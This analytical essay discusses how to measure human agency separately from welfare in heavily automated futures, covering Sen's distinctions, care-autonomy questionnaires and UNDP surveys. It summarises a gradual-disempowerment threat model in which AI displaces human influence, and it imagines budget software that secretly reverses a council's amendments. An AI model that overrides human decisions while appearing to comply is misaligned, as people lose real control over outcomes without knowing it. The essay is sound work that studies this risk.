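# Measuring human agency separately from human welfare in heavily automated futures

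## Agency and welfare as two separate quantities

In development economics and political philosophy, agency is the ability of a person or group to set goals and shape events in line with them, whether or not this makes them better off. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, which statisticians measure through health, income, satisfaction or feelings. The two usually rise and fall together. Someone who is ill, destitute or unable to read has a worse life and also less power to change it, so measures of welfare also capture a fair amount of agency. Artificial intelligence (AI) could break this link. If machines did most of the work and made most of the decisions, people could have good lives but little say in them.

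Suppose a statistician visits a country where AI systems run the farms and hospitals, draft the laws and decide where to invest. Incomes are high because the government pays everyone a share of what the machines earn. People live long and report high satisfaction. She would be right to conclude that welfare is high. But her figures would not measure whether anything would go differently if the residents wanted it to, such as whether a vote would move money from one budget to another, or whether a patient could turn down a care plan and get a different one.

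### Sen's two distinctions

The usual tools for separating agency from welfare come from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who calls welfare "well-being". *Agency, functioning, and capability* (Crocker, 2008) identifies two distinctions at the base of Sen's ethics. The first is between agency and well-being, and the second is between achievement (what a person gets or brings about) and freedom (what a person is in a position to get or bring about). Combining the two distinctions gives four categories. *Sen and Nussbaum* (Keleher, 2014) defines them roughly as follows, with an everyday example of each added here.

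| | Agency | Welfare (Sen's "well-being") |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | The person realises goals that she has chosen and has reason to pursue. *A campaigner forces a polluting factory to close and ruins her health doing it.* | The life that the person actually leads is a good one for her. *A retired man eats well, sleeps well and sees his friends.* |
| **Freedom** | The person can choose goals and bring them about. *A tenant could get the rules of her building changed, and has so far left them alone.* | The person can have the things that make up a good life. *A man on a religious fast could sit down to a meal at any time.* |

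In Sen's terms for the welfare column, "functionings" are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or moving about, and a person's "capability" is the range of functionings open to her. The example of the fasting man comes from *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 2024), the text of lectures Sen gave in Cambridge in 1985. Sen compares him with a woman who is starving because she is poor. The two are equally undernourished, but only the man could choose to eat.

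Agency covers a wider range of goals than welfare does. Keleher's examples include good nourishment, a sports car, the protection of the environment and the demise of one's enemies, all of which count as long as the person has chosen them herself. Sen separates agency from welfare by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If your misery makes me miserable, helping you may make me better off, so it can count toward my own welfare. But if I help you even though it leaves me worse off overall, I am acting on a commitment, and my success counts only as agency.

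Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, describes agency and well-being as two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". If agency reduced to welfare, any two people with equal welfare would have equal agency, so a single pair with equal welfare and unequal agency would refute the reduction. Keleher describes a woman who has a nice house, plenty to eat and good clothes, but may not choose how to dress or whom to invite for a meal. A neighbour with the same house, food and clothes who decides these things for herself would have more agency but the same welfare, assuming that the first woman does not mind (a large assumption, discussed below). Welfare does not reduce to agency either. Sen's example is a person who fights successfully for a cause and dies for it, which may be a great achievement of agency without a corresponding gain in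 welfare.

These cases show that agency and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, gives reasons to expect the two to rise and fall together in ordinary conditions. A person's own welfare is normally among her goals, and deprivation such as illiteracy or bad health damages both. So a survey of a poor country might well find a strong correlation, and welfare could then serve as a rough proxy for agency there. The proxy is least reliable where someone else supplies the welfare. Hicks cites Sen's distinction between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, whom others act on, though for the patient's own benefit. In a rich society under automated care, almost everyone could be a patient in this sense.

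G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, thought that Sen made too much of activity. As Pettit (2001) reports it, Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what is in it. Cohen replied that people can also fare well because somebody looks after them. Pettit thinks the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. For the purpose of measurement, though, it does little harm and may even help. If being looked after can be as good for a person as managing alone, then a high welfare score carries still less information about who is in charge. (Whether agency has value of its own is a further dispute, and nobody has to settle it before measuring agency.)

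### What a welfare statistic measures

Objective measures describe a person's circumstances regardless of how she feels about them. Income, length of life and years of schooling are the common ones. The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index combines income, education and health. The choice of objective measure can reverse a ranking. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compared countries using figures for 1984. South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years.

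Life-satisfaction measures rest on a person's own judgement of her life as a whole. She typically places it on a ladder from zero, the worst life she can imagine for herself, to ten, the best. Measures of feelings instead record her moods, such as how happy, anxious or bored she was yesterday or is right now. The answers can differ because judging a life is not the same as enjoying it. Sen points out that a person can learn to be happy without something she still values. Her mood would then be good, but she might be more guarded in judging her life.

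Economists have also inferred welfare from choices, assuming that whatever a person picks must be better for her than the alternatives she could have had. Sen rejects this because it confounds choosing with benefiting. People do things for national pride, their football team or a great-aunt, and the effect on their own welfare may be quite secondary. The method would count the campaigner's ruined health as part of a welfare gain because she chose the campaign, so it rules out by definition any difference between agency and welfare, which is what the statistician wants to observe.

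### Why high welfare can hide a loss of control

People adapt to what they have. Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen does not believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied, and it is hard to disagree. In his account, people with little hope stop wanting what they cannot get, because wanting it would only bring disappointment. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of people who are objectively very sick but say, and believe, that their health is fine.

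In all of these cases, objective measures can reveal problems that satisfaction surveys miss. A doctor can examine the sick people, and an economist can look up the exploited man's wages. In the automated country, wages and health are good, so these checks would not detect the lack of influence that people there would have adapted to. Sen's examples provide no evidence on whether people adapt to lost influence as they adapt to poverty, or how quickly. People who grow up after the change seem likely to adapt, because they would have nothing to compare it with. People who remember having a say might resent losing it for decades, and a satisfaction survey would then detect some of that resentment.

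Welfare statistics can also miss a loss of control because a good outcome looks the same whoever chose it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, imagines a woman, Natasha, who decides to go out for the evening. He then supposes that authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but Sen says the order still violates the process aspect of her freedom, which concerns how things come about. Had the guardians made her stay in and polish other people's shoes, they would also have badly damaged the opportunity aspect, which concerns what she is able to get. Keleher gives a political example in which armed supporters of a candidate force a woman to vote for him. She had meant to vote for him all along, so the vote count is the same as if she had been left alone.

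Standard consumer theory contains an exact version of this blind spot. Let $S$ be the set of options that a person can afford and $u(x)$ the utility she gets from option $x$. The theory values the whole set by its best member:

$$V(S) = \max_{x \in S} u(x)$$

If a consumer loses every option except the best one, $x^*$, the value of what remains is $u(x^*)$. So $V(\{x^*\}) = V(S)$, and under the theory she is exactly as well off as before, even though she has no choice left. Sen objects that this follows only if choice is valuable only as a means to the thing chosen. He adds that a person's freedom can shrink even when her behaviour does not change, so how much freedom she has and how much it benefits her are separate questions.

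The same holds for any welfare measure $W(x)$ that depends only on the outcome $x$, such as income or life expectancy. If the residents of one country choose $x$ and a machine picks the same $x$ for the residents of another, then $W(x)$ is equal in both. Surveys of satisfaction and feelings could still differ between the two countries, at least in principle, because people may mind being managed. Natasha probably would, and Keleher expects the coerced voter's resentment to offset or outweigh any pleasure she takes in the vote. But once people have stopped minding, the surveys will record the same contentment in both countries.

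One could try to fix the welfare measure itself. Sen suggests describing functionings in a "refined" way, so that choosing A when B is also available counts as a different thing from choosing A when it is the only option. Fasting then differs from starving even as an achievement. This is philosophically attractive, but the refined measure would mix the quality of the outcome with the presence of a choice, so a large enough improvement in outcomes could hide the loss of the choice. Sen himself doubts that this would fully fix the measure. He holds that capability is a good guide to opportunities but cannot deal adequately with processes.

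### Gradual disempowerment

Sen's examples concern individuals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a reason to expect the same split between welfare and agency across whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It does not require machines to rebel or their abilities to improve suddenly.

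Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than open steering to keep the systems in line with what people want, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

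If AI does the work, the systems no longer depend on people, and people lose some of their explicit influence too, since a strike has little force when no employer needs the strikers. Competition encourages this, because a firm that keeps humans in its decisions may lose to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. People also cannot count on one system to correct another, because the systems influence each other. For instance, if the state taxes the machines and supports everyone from the proceeds, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them, much as in countries that live off oil. The argument ends with the systems drifting together until people can neither command resources nor influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues think could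 plausibly end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a harsher form of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their influence shrinks. The economy grows and people live on dividends or a basic income, but more and more activity serves ends that no human chose. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to word them. Human culture might even flourish while becoming marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but still marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, the law becomes too complex for anyone to follow unaided, and the state may come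 to treat human decisions as a security risk.

Welfare statistics would quickly show absolute disempowerment, first in food prices and then in death rates. They would not show relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues say apparent prosperity could mask. They consider it an enormous loss even if the quality of life never falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. That is a judgement about the value of agency, but relying on welfare statistics also carries a practical risk. If relative disempowerment became absolute, the statistics would show the harm only after people had lost the means to respond.

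This argument is based on incentives and supported by historical parallels, with no estimate of how far the process has gone. Its weakest step is probably the inference that people will lose control once institutions no longer need them. They could still hold the vote, and constitutions and courts might keep that vote effective for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pressures in one system spill over into the others, so people would have less and less economic and cultural power with which to defend the vote. That seems plausible, but welfare data can't test it, because it is a claim about how much influence people have and how that influence changes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for direct indicators of human influence and sketch some for each system.

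A hypothetical town, Ostrey, shows what such indicators would have to detect. One automated service sets and pays every household's income, and another runs health and home care, including appointments and medication. Software also drafts and carries out the public budget. The residents are healthy, comfortable and content, and they say so when asked. They still elect a council, which votes on the budget every spring and has so far passed it without amendment. These facts are consistent with two possibilities. In the first, the councillors leave the budget alone because they like it, and if they moved money from the roads to the library, the library would get it. In the second, the software would log the amendment but shift the money back under another heading within a few months. Incomes, health, moods and the council's voting record are the same in both cases.

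## Deciding what counts as control when others do the work

How many people in Ostrey control their own care depends on what "control" means. Suppose the town's care service cooks for an elderly resident, cleans her flat, helps her dress and fills her pill box. She has very little control if that means doing things for herself, but she might have as much as ever if it means deciding what the service does.

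Researchers on ageing and disability have dealt with this problem for decades, because the people they study often rely on others to wash, dress, eat or leave the house.

### Deciding and doing

In 1988 the ethicist Bart Collopy argued that disputes about autonomy in long-term care can arise because people miss basic distinctions within the concept, and he examined six of them. The most useful one for measurement is between decisional autonomy (deciding what happens, even if someone or something else carries it out) and executional autonomy (carrying out one's decisions oneself). An article in *Health Care Ethics USA* describes frail elderly patients who can make their own decisions but may be unable to act on them. If staff confuse the two abilities, they may take over a patient's decisions along with her tasks. A statistician can make the same mistake by counting the tasks that people do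 unaided, which would give a very low score to a paralysed woman who runs a household and a business through assistants.

Collopy's other five distinctions also bear on what a questionnaire should cover (the examples are not his):

- Direct or delegated: a resident chooses her meals herself, or asks her daughter to choose them.
- Competent or incapacitated: a man refuses an operation after weighing the risks, or refuses it in a delirium.
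- Authentic or inauthentic: a request fits what someone has cared about all her life, or is badly out of character.
- Immediate or long-range: a patient gets his way today by skipping physiotherapy, or keeps the ability to walk next year.
- Negative or positive: nobody stops a resident from going out, or somebody actually pushes her wheelchair.

Delegated control is particularly hard to assess over time in automated care, since people are likely to set up a service once and leave it running. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* criticises a standard account in medical ethics for treating consent as something a patient gives once, for one treatment. Nursing-home staff keep monitoring residents and adjusting their care, so a resident's control depends on whether she can revise or reverse earlier decisions. Likewise, if someone accepted an automated care service five years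 ago, a survey should measure whether she can still change things like her bedtime.

Doing things themselves still matters to some people. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* collects remarks by aged care residents. One was glad to set their own schedule, and another wanted to "make my bed myself". Decisional autonomy can cover the second case too, if the resident can tell staff to leave the bed to her. It no longer does once she has lost the ability through disuse, because she can't take the task back.

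### Independence as directing one's help

Disabled activists drew a similar distinction for political reasons. The independent living movement took shape in Berkeley, California, where activists opened the first Center for Independent Living in 1972. Rehabilitation professionals had tended to regard patients as independent if they could wash, dress and cook unaided. The activists thought independence meant directing one's own help. They wanted disabled people to live in ordinary homes and to choose, train, schedule and, if necessary, dismiss their own assistants. On this view, someone who dresses in fifteen minutes with an assistant and then goes to work is more independent than someone who spends two hours dressing alone and is too tired to go out.

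This seems right as an account of agency, since the person with the assistant can bring about more of what she wants. But it depends on her having real authority over the assistant. If a company sends whoever is free, whenever suits its schedule, she gets the same help with much less control over it.

Supported decision-making extends the idea from carrying out tasks to making decisions. A person picks people she trusts to explain the information, talk through the options and communicate her choice, but she makes the choice herself. Under guardianship, by contrast, a court appoints someone to decide for a person it considers incapable. The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity.

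Needing help with a decision does not by itself mean that a person lacks decisional autonomy, but support can be hard to tell from steering. A supporter who chooses which options to mention, and in which order, can determine the outcome without overruling anybody. An observer who saw only the final "yes" would record a decision by the person whether they had been supported or steered.

### Five questionnaires

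CASP-19 measures quality of life in early old age through 19 statements about control, autonomy, self-realisation and pleasure. *Psychometric properties and confirmatory factor analysis of the CASP-19* explains that respondents mark how often each statement applies to them, from "never" (0 points) to "often" (3 points), with scoring reversed for negative statements. *Associations of childhood health and financial situation with quality of life* gives sample items from a 12-item version. Respondents judge whether their age prevents them from doing things they like to do (control), whether they can do the things they want to do (autonomy), and whether they look forward to each day (pleasure).

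The full version of CASP-19 has separate scores for control (up to 12) and autonomy (up to 15), according to *Impact of a patient-centered medical home demonstration on quality of life*. A measure of agency could use those two scores but not the total of up to 57, because someone could lose control and make up the points on the pleasure items. *Quality of life in older adults with mood states* cites a correlation of 0.63 between CASP-19 and an index of life satisfaction as evidence that the scale is valid. That supports CASP-19 as a quality-of-life scale, but it also means that the scale shares about 40% of its variance with life satisfaction, which a measure of agency should distinguish from agency. The control and autonomy items also fail to separate deciding from doing. A woman with bad hips who directs a gardener might reasonably answer either that her age stops her from gardening or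 that it doesn't.

The Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire (IPA), which Mieke Cardol and B. A. de Jong developed in the Netherlands, is better suited to the gardener example. Respondents complete sentences such as "My chances of getting washed and dressed the way I wish are" with answers from "very good" (0) to "very poor" (4), so a high score means little control. According to the English text in *Permissions to Use the IPA* (2017), the housework questions concern whether people can decide when and how a task is done, "even if you don't do it yourself". Berenschot and Grift (2019), in *Validity and reliability of the (adjusted) Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire*, say the wording emphasises decisional over executional autonomy.

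The IPA also has a second, separately scored set of questions on whether limits in each area of life cause no, minor or major problems. These could help to detect adaptation. For example, a resident might report that her chance of going to bed when she wants to is very poor but that this is not a problem for her. Unfortunately for this purpose, Berenschot and Grift dropped these questions when they adapted the IPA for Dutch municipalities. Some of the main items, such as those on the respect respondents receive from acquaintances, have little to do with control, so an agency measure should probably use the autonomy subscales rather than all 32 items.

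In *Development and psychometric properties of the Maastricht Personal Autonomy Questionnaire (MPAQ)*, Mars, van Eijk and colleagues (2014) defined autonomy as the match between how people want to arrange their lives and how their lives actually are. The questionnaire's 16 items form three scales, which cover how much autonomy people have, how they work on it and what dilemmas they face. In *Conceptualizing autonomy in the context of chronic physical illness*, Mars and colleagues (2008) had given good reasons for looking at this match. They argued that interference by others can enable as well as disable a chronically ill person, and that what matters is whether she can achieve what she wants. *Person‐Directed Staffing and Quality of Life* applies a similar principle to outings. People score 1 if they want to go shopping as often as they do now, and 0 if they would rather go more or less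 often. This scoring avoids crediting someone with a better life merely because staff take him along on every trip.

The trouble is that people can improve the match by wanting less. Mars and colleagues accept this as a way to restore autonomy, but they say that it becomes questionable if people have not thought carefully about the change, or if better surroundings would have made it unnecessary. Let $w$ be what a resident wants and $x(w)$ what the care service does when she wants it. If she now wants $w_0$, a matching measure gives full marks when

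$$x(w_0) = w_0$$

For her to have control, $x(w) = w$ must also hold for other things she might come to want. A service that does $w_0$ regardless of her wishes scores perfectly on matching. She might well report plenty of control over it (perceived control), but she would have no effective control, meaning that the outcome would not change if she chose differently.

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) measures control over daily life with a single item. The wording in *Dutch translation and cross-cultural validation of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* defines control as "having the choice to do things or have things done for you", as and when the respondent likes. Respondents choose one of four answers: as much control as they want (3 points), adequate control (2), some but not enough (1) or none (0). The top answer has the same weakness as the Maastricht questionnaire,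 because someone who wants no control can truthfully choose it.

Still, ASCOT provides some of the best evidence that in practice people can decide what happens without doing it themselves. *Cross-cultural adaptation and construct validity of the German version* compares answers to the control item with respondents' health. Of the 267 care users who reported as much control as they wanted, 57% had moderate or extreme problems with self-care, compared with 94% of the 34 in the lowest control category. Physical dependence seems to make control harder to keep, but by people's own account it does not rule control out.

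Some versions of ASCOT also include a question on how much control people would have without their care services. In *Validity and reliability of the Norwegian Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*, 68% of nursing-home residents and 38% of people with home care expected they would have none. Those answers measure dependence on care rather than control over it. A survey of people who rely on AI services would need to measure both.

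The fifth questionnaire comes from National Core Indicators, a US programme that surveys adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who use state services. It records who made particular choices. For example, 57% of people living outside the family home chose where they live or had some input in choosing. National Core Indicators' *National Report 2024-25 Choice and Decision-Making* (2026) averages such items into two scales. Everyday Choices, which covers daily schedules, spending money and free time, was 89%. Life Decisions, which covers homes, housemates, work, day activities and staff, was 59%. The gap was much wider in South Carolina, where the scores were 85% and 28%.

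The scoring treats people who decide with help the same as people who decide alone, which fits supported decision-making. Counting "some input" as a positive answer is more doubtful, since a person can have some input into a decision that somebody else makes.

The same survey contains a hint of adaptation. In institutions, 88% of residents decided how to spend their free time, alone or with help, compared with 98% of people in their own homes. Yet 95% of those in institutions had enough choice about their free time, against 94% of those in their own homes. The differences are small, and National Core Indicators did not test them for significance. But they are what one would expect to see if people in institutions had come to want less choice. (Staff may also have answered for some residents, and answered generously.)

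### Reliability

Researchers measure reliability in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to items on the same scale correlate. An intraclass correlation from a retest measures how consistent people's scores are when they answer again later. Cohen's kappa measures how often two interviewers record the same answer, corrected for chance. A value of 1 is perfect on all three. The IPA figures below come from a review of questionnaires, *Quality of life questionnaires in patients with acromegaly*, and the US survey figures come from the *Review of Psychometric Testing* by National Core Indicators (2026).

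| Questionnaire | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CASP-19 | Alpha, by domain | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| IPA | Alpha, by subscale | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| IPA | Retest correlation, four subscales | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Maastricht questionnaire | Retest correlation | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| National Core Indicators | Average kappa in three studies | 0.79 to 0.90 |

ASCOT measures control with a single item, so alpha, a measure of internal consistency, can't be calculated for it. National Core Indicators describes the internal consistency of its two choice scales as adequate. Its kappas, which measure agreement between interviewers, come from small studies of 16 to 25 interviews each. They would be just as high if both interviewers recorded a resident's mistaken belief that she could change her care.

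The IPA looks best in the table, but a steady score is not much use if it doesn't change when people's lives do. Berenschot and Grift report that earlier research found moderate to no responsiveness in two IPA subscales, including the one on autonomy indoors, which covers washing, dressing and going to bed. The Maastricht questionnaire responded more to deterioration than to improvement. The average score of patients who had deteriorated changed by 0.54, well above the 0.11 that Mars and colleagues regarded as the smallest real difference for a group, while the average score of patients who had improved changed by only 0.07. This is better than the reverse for measuring gradual disempowerment, which would be a deterioration. However, a decline over decades would be harder to detect, because respondents might adapt to it.

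### When a carer answers

Some people cannot answer a questionnaire, and leaving them out would probably remove many of those with the least control. The National Core Indicators survey lets only the person herself answer its section on feelings and satisfaction. Of the 30,888 people in the latest survey, 59.5% gave valid answers to that section, according to the *National Report 2024-25 Overview and Methodology* (2026). The rate was 99.6% for the section that a proxy, such as a relative, friend or member of staff, can also answer. This second section includes the questions on choice, on the grounds that other people can observe who decides.

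I'm inclined to doubt that they always can, particularly when the observer is one of the candidates.

A support worker may believe that she helps a client plan his day when in fact she plans it for him. As precautions, National Core Indicators bars case managers from acting as proxies and, if both the person and a proxy answer, has the interviewer record the person's answer as long as it seems reliable. The programme also cites research in which proxies and individuals disagreed most on subjective matters and less on observable behaviour. That supports using proxies for questions such as how often somebody goes shopping. Choice falls somewhere in between, because an observer can see that a man went to bed at nine but not always who decided that he should.

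Stancliffe and Parmenter, who developed a Choice Questionnaire for people with intellectual disability in the 1990s, found it reliable whether the person or a proxy completed it. This does not show that the two would give the same answers, because a resident could consistently report little choice while a carer consistently reports plenty.

Carers can also influence answers without answering for the respondent. Berenschot and Grift let relatives and care providers help people with intellectual disabilities fill in the form. They told the helpers to put the client's perspective first, but accepted some risk that the helpers' own views would affect the answers.

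Carers sometimes decide whether a person takes part in a survey. National Core Indicators examined non-response in two states. In one, refusals by caregivers made up 41% of the non-responses with a documented reason, and refusals by the people themselves made up 2%. In the other, refusals by others made up 26% and refusals by the people themselves 9%. If the carers who refuse also tend to be more controlling, which is plausible but unproven, the survey will overstate how much control people have.

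### From carers to AI services

A survey of people who rely on AI should give more weight to what they decide than to what they do themselves, as the IPA does. A count of the tasks people do unaided would fall whenever they bought a useful machine, even if they completely controlled what it did. Recording which tasks people could take back would still be useful, because people lose skills they don't practice.

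Small and large choices need separate scores. *Self‐ and Caregiver‐Reported Choice‐Making in Autistic Adults* points out that developers of choice scales have tended to adapt older scales, which focus on common everyday choices because these apply to most respondents and so leave little missing data. Most of the scales leave out decisions about sexuality. A similar survey about life with AI would cover music, meals and room temperature, which automated services will probably let people adjust in great detail. Respondents could score close to 100% on it even if they had no say in where they live or whether they can leave the service.

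The person's own answers should take precedence, and proxy answers should go in a separate column so readers can compare the two. An AI assistant that fills in forms for its user would be a new kind of proxy, and a poor one for questions about how much the user controls the assistant.

In some respects an AI service could be easier to direct than a carer. It doesn't get tired or work shifts, and it can repeat a task as many times as the person wants. The independent living movement's model might therefore work better with machines than it did with agency staff, at least for physical help.

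The comparison is much weaker where the service knows more than the person. A carer is usually no more capable than her client in the matters they deal with together, so he can tell when the soup is too salty or she has skipped the ironing. Someone whose AI service plans her medical treatment, finances and legal affairs may be unable to judge its work or think of an alternative. She would still approve each plan, so a survey that records who decides would count the decision as hers, even if she could never have reached a different one. Supported decision-making has the same limit, because it depends on the person being able to question her supporters and notice when they are pushing her, which is harder if they are far better at arguing than she is.

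Carers also work for only a few people at a time. A client who dislikes one can ask for another, who will have different habits. In the US survey, 63% of people had chosen their staff or knew that they could request a change. If one AI system serves millions of people, a rival service might run on the same model, and a change to the system's default settings could alter millions of daily routines overnight without any of those people deciding on it. Asking people only about their own care would not reveal this. Every resident of Ostrey could truthfully report that she can move her own medical appointments, even if the whole town could not change the service's rule for who gets treated first.

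## Asking people how much control they have

The cheapest way to find out how much control people have is to ask them. Such a survey needs at least two questions, one about people's own lives and one about politics. The World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in dozens of countries since the early 1980s, includes both.

To measure personal control, interviewers explain that some people feel they choose freely and control their lives, while others feel that nothing they do affects what happens to them. Respondents then rate how much choice and control they have over how their lives turn out, from 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice"). To measure political influence, respondents rate how much the political system gives people like them a say in what the government does, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "a great deal".

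### The agency gap

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) turns the answers into two percentages, which it calls agency gaps. On the question about people's own lives, it treats an answer of 1 to 3 as an acute gap, 4 to 7 as a moderate gap and 8 to 10 as no gap. On the political question, it counts every answer except "a lot" or "a great deal" as a gap. UNDP's *Expanding agency for collective action* (2024), a chapter of the Human Development Report for 2023/24, applies these rules to World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2022. About half of people did not report high control over their own lives, and 68% reported little influence on their government's decisions.

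UNDP contrasts these figures with the world's income, health and education, which were reaching peak levels. It concludes that governments should pursue agency as an objective in its own right, since welfare does not automatically bring it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The figure of one half depends on UNDP's decision to set the cutoff at 8, and there is no common scale for judging whether that figure is low compared with a record income. Better evidence would be that perceived control had risen more slowly than welfare over the same years, or that it was much lower in some countries than in others with the same welfare.

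UNDP's wording also makes the gaps sound larger than they are. UNDP writes that about half the world's people "report not being in control of their own lives", but this half includes people who answered 7 out of 10. The 68% also includes people who think they have "some" say. Because UNDP gave every country equal weight, the figures describe the average country in the survey rather than the average person in the world.

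The answers vary with income. People in the poorest tenth are about three times as likely to report very low control as people in the richer half. The share reporting very high control is low and fairly flat across the poorer half, and then rises with income. Some of this must reflect effective control, since a person with savings can leave a bad job or a bad landlord. But people who are comfortable may also give higher scores because they are comfortable. (Researchers can test for this by checking how far the answers overlap with life satisfaction.)

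In Ostrey, the two explanations would be hard to separate. If the income service doubled everyone's payments, residents could buy more and travel further, so they would have good reason to report more control over their lives. But they would have no more control over the service, which could halve the payments the next year. A single rating of "the way your life turns out" combines both kinds of control, and each respondent decides how much weight to give each.

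The political question has a different problem. In an electorate of 50 million, one voter almost never changes the result, so "very little" can be an accurate answer in a healthy democracy. The phrase "people like you" is probably meant to make respondents think of a group, but that group could be pensioners, farmers, their region or their income bracket. The 68% therefore doesn't show whether citizens have collectively lost control of their government or each hold a tiny share of that control.

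People who like the results might also infer that they have a say. UNDP found that people who feel heard have more confidence in their government, whatever level of corruption they perceive, and it takes this as a reason to give people more say. The causation could also run the other way, with people who approve of a government assuming that it listens to them. The residents of Ostrey are content with their budget, so many of them would presumably report having a say in it, whether or not the software would implement an amendment.

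Another UNDP finding suggests that the question about personal control could miss gradual disempowerment for a long time. About a third of people report high control over their lives but do not trust others, and the link between control and trust has weakened over several decades. UNDP is concerned because people who don't trust each other find it harder to cooperate, even though they may run their own affairs very well. If AI weakened elections and strikes before it affected people's daily routines, scores for personal control could stay high.

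### What people expect from AI

The World Values Survey interviews ended in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. UNDP has since commissioned the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, mostly by telephone, between November 2024 and January 2025. According to UNDP, 63% of the world's population lives in those countries.

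UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025) repeats the 1-to-10 question about control over one's life. Respondents then use the same scale to predict how much choice and control they will have in five years, as AI and other digital technologies become a larger part of daily life. They also say how far they agree that they are exposed to AI more than they want, and that they are confident they can control their interactions with it.

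UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, compares the share of people who feel highly in control now with the share who expect to in five years. Older people in both poor and rich countries expect to have less control, and younger people are less pessimistic. UNDP suggests several reasons. Remote monitoring may replace visits, and older people may have to give up privacy to keep living at home. They also trust the technology less: 48% are confident that AI systems are designed to act in society's best interest, compared with 68% of younger people.

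A simpler explanation is that they will be five years older. A woman of 75 might expect to have less control at 80 because of her hips and eyesight, even if AI did not exist. UNDP mentioned AI to everyone, so it cannot separate the expected effects of aging and AI. A future survey could leave AI out of the question for a random half of respondents. The difference between the halves would be the effect that people expect from AI, or at least the effect of being reminded of it.

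Counting only people above a cut-off also loses information. Someone who expects to fall from 10 to 8 does not affect UNDP's comparison, while someone who expects to fall from 8 to 7 counts as losing high control. Adding the average change in score would be useful. Breaking the results down by country would be harder, because the survey reached only 4,345 people aged 60 or over, according to UNDP, or roughly 200 per country.

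Comparing UNDP's new survey with the older World Values Survey would be a risky way to judge whether perceived control has changed since chatbots spread. The World Values Survey relies mainly on in-person interviews, whereas UNDP's pollsters used the telephone in 19 countries and the web in Germany and the United States. People may rate their lives differently when they are talking to somebody, and the two surveys cover different sets of countries.

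In the 2025 report, UNDP defines agency much as Sen does and calls for new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that take it into account. Current benchmarks mostly measure technical performance, such as whether a model can pass a bar exam. A higher score does not show whether the model's users will gain or lose choices they value. UNDP recommends observing how people interact with AI in different settings, since many of the effects depend on the users as well as the model. For now, though, its own figures on agency come from what people say about themselves.

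### Asking why people act

The development economist Sabina Alkire reviewed this kind of measure in *Subjective Quantitative Studies of Human Agency* (2005). She drew mostly on psychology, where researchers had studied self-direction, autonomy and self-efficacy (a person's belief that she can do what a task requires) largely separately from development economics. A person can be high in one of these and low in another. A conscript, for example, may have high self-efficacy because he is sure he can carry out his orders, but low autonomy because he had no part in choosing them.

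Following Sen's distinction between agency and well-being, Alkire also warned against treating agency as one more dimension of well-being, like health or income. If the campaigner's success in closing the factory counted toward her well-being, it would partly offset the damage to her health in the figures. The opposite mistake is more likely in an automated society, where very good health could offset having no say in the same figures.

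One measure from the psychological research avoids asking people how much control they feel they have. Richard Ryan and James Connell introduced the Relative Autonomy Index in 1989, in work on why schoolchildren do their homework and other tasks. The idea is that people are more autonomous when they act for reasons they accept as their own. Researchers pick an activity and ask how well each of several reasons for doing it applies, for example from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The version in development surveys, including the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, uses three reasons:

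- External pressure ($E$): someone would punish the person or withhold something if she did otherwise.
- Guilt or approval ($G$): she would feel ashamed, or wants others to think well of her.
- Own values ($V$): she thinks the activity is important.

The index is a weighted sum of the three scores:

$$\text{RAI} = -2E - G + 3V$$

Guilt has a smaller negative weight than external pressure because the person has partly accepted the demand as her own. The original version includes enjoyment as a fourth reason, and it weights external pressure at −2, guilt at −1, the person's own values at +1 and enjoyment at +2. Dropping enjoyment and adding its weight to that of the person's own values gives the +3.

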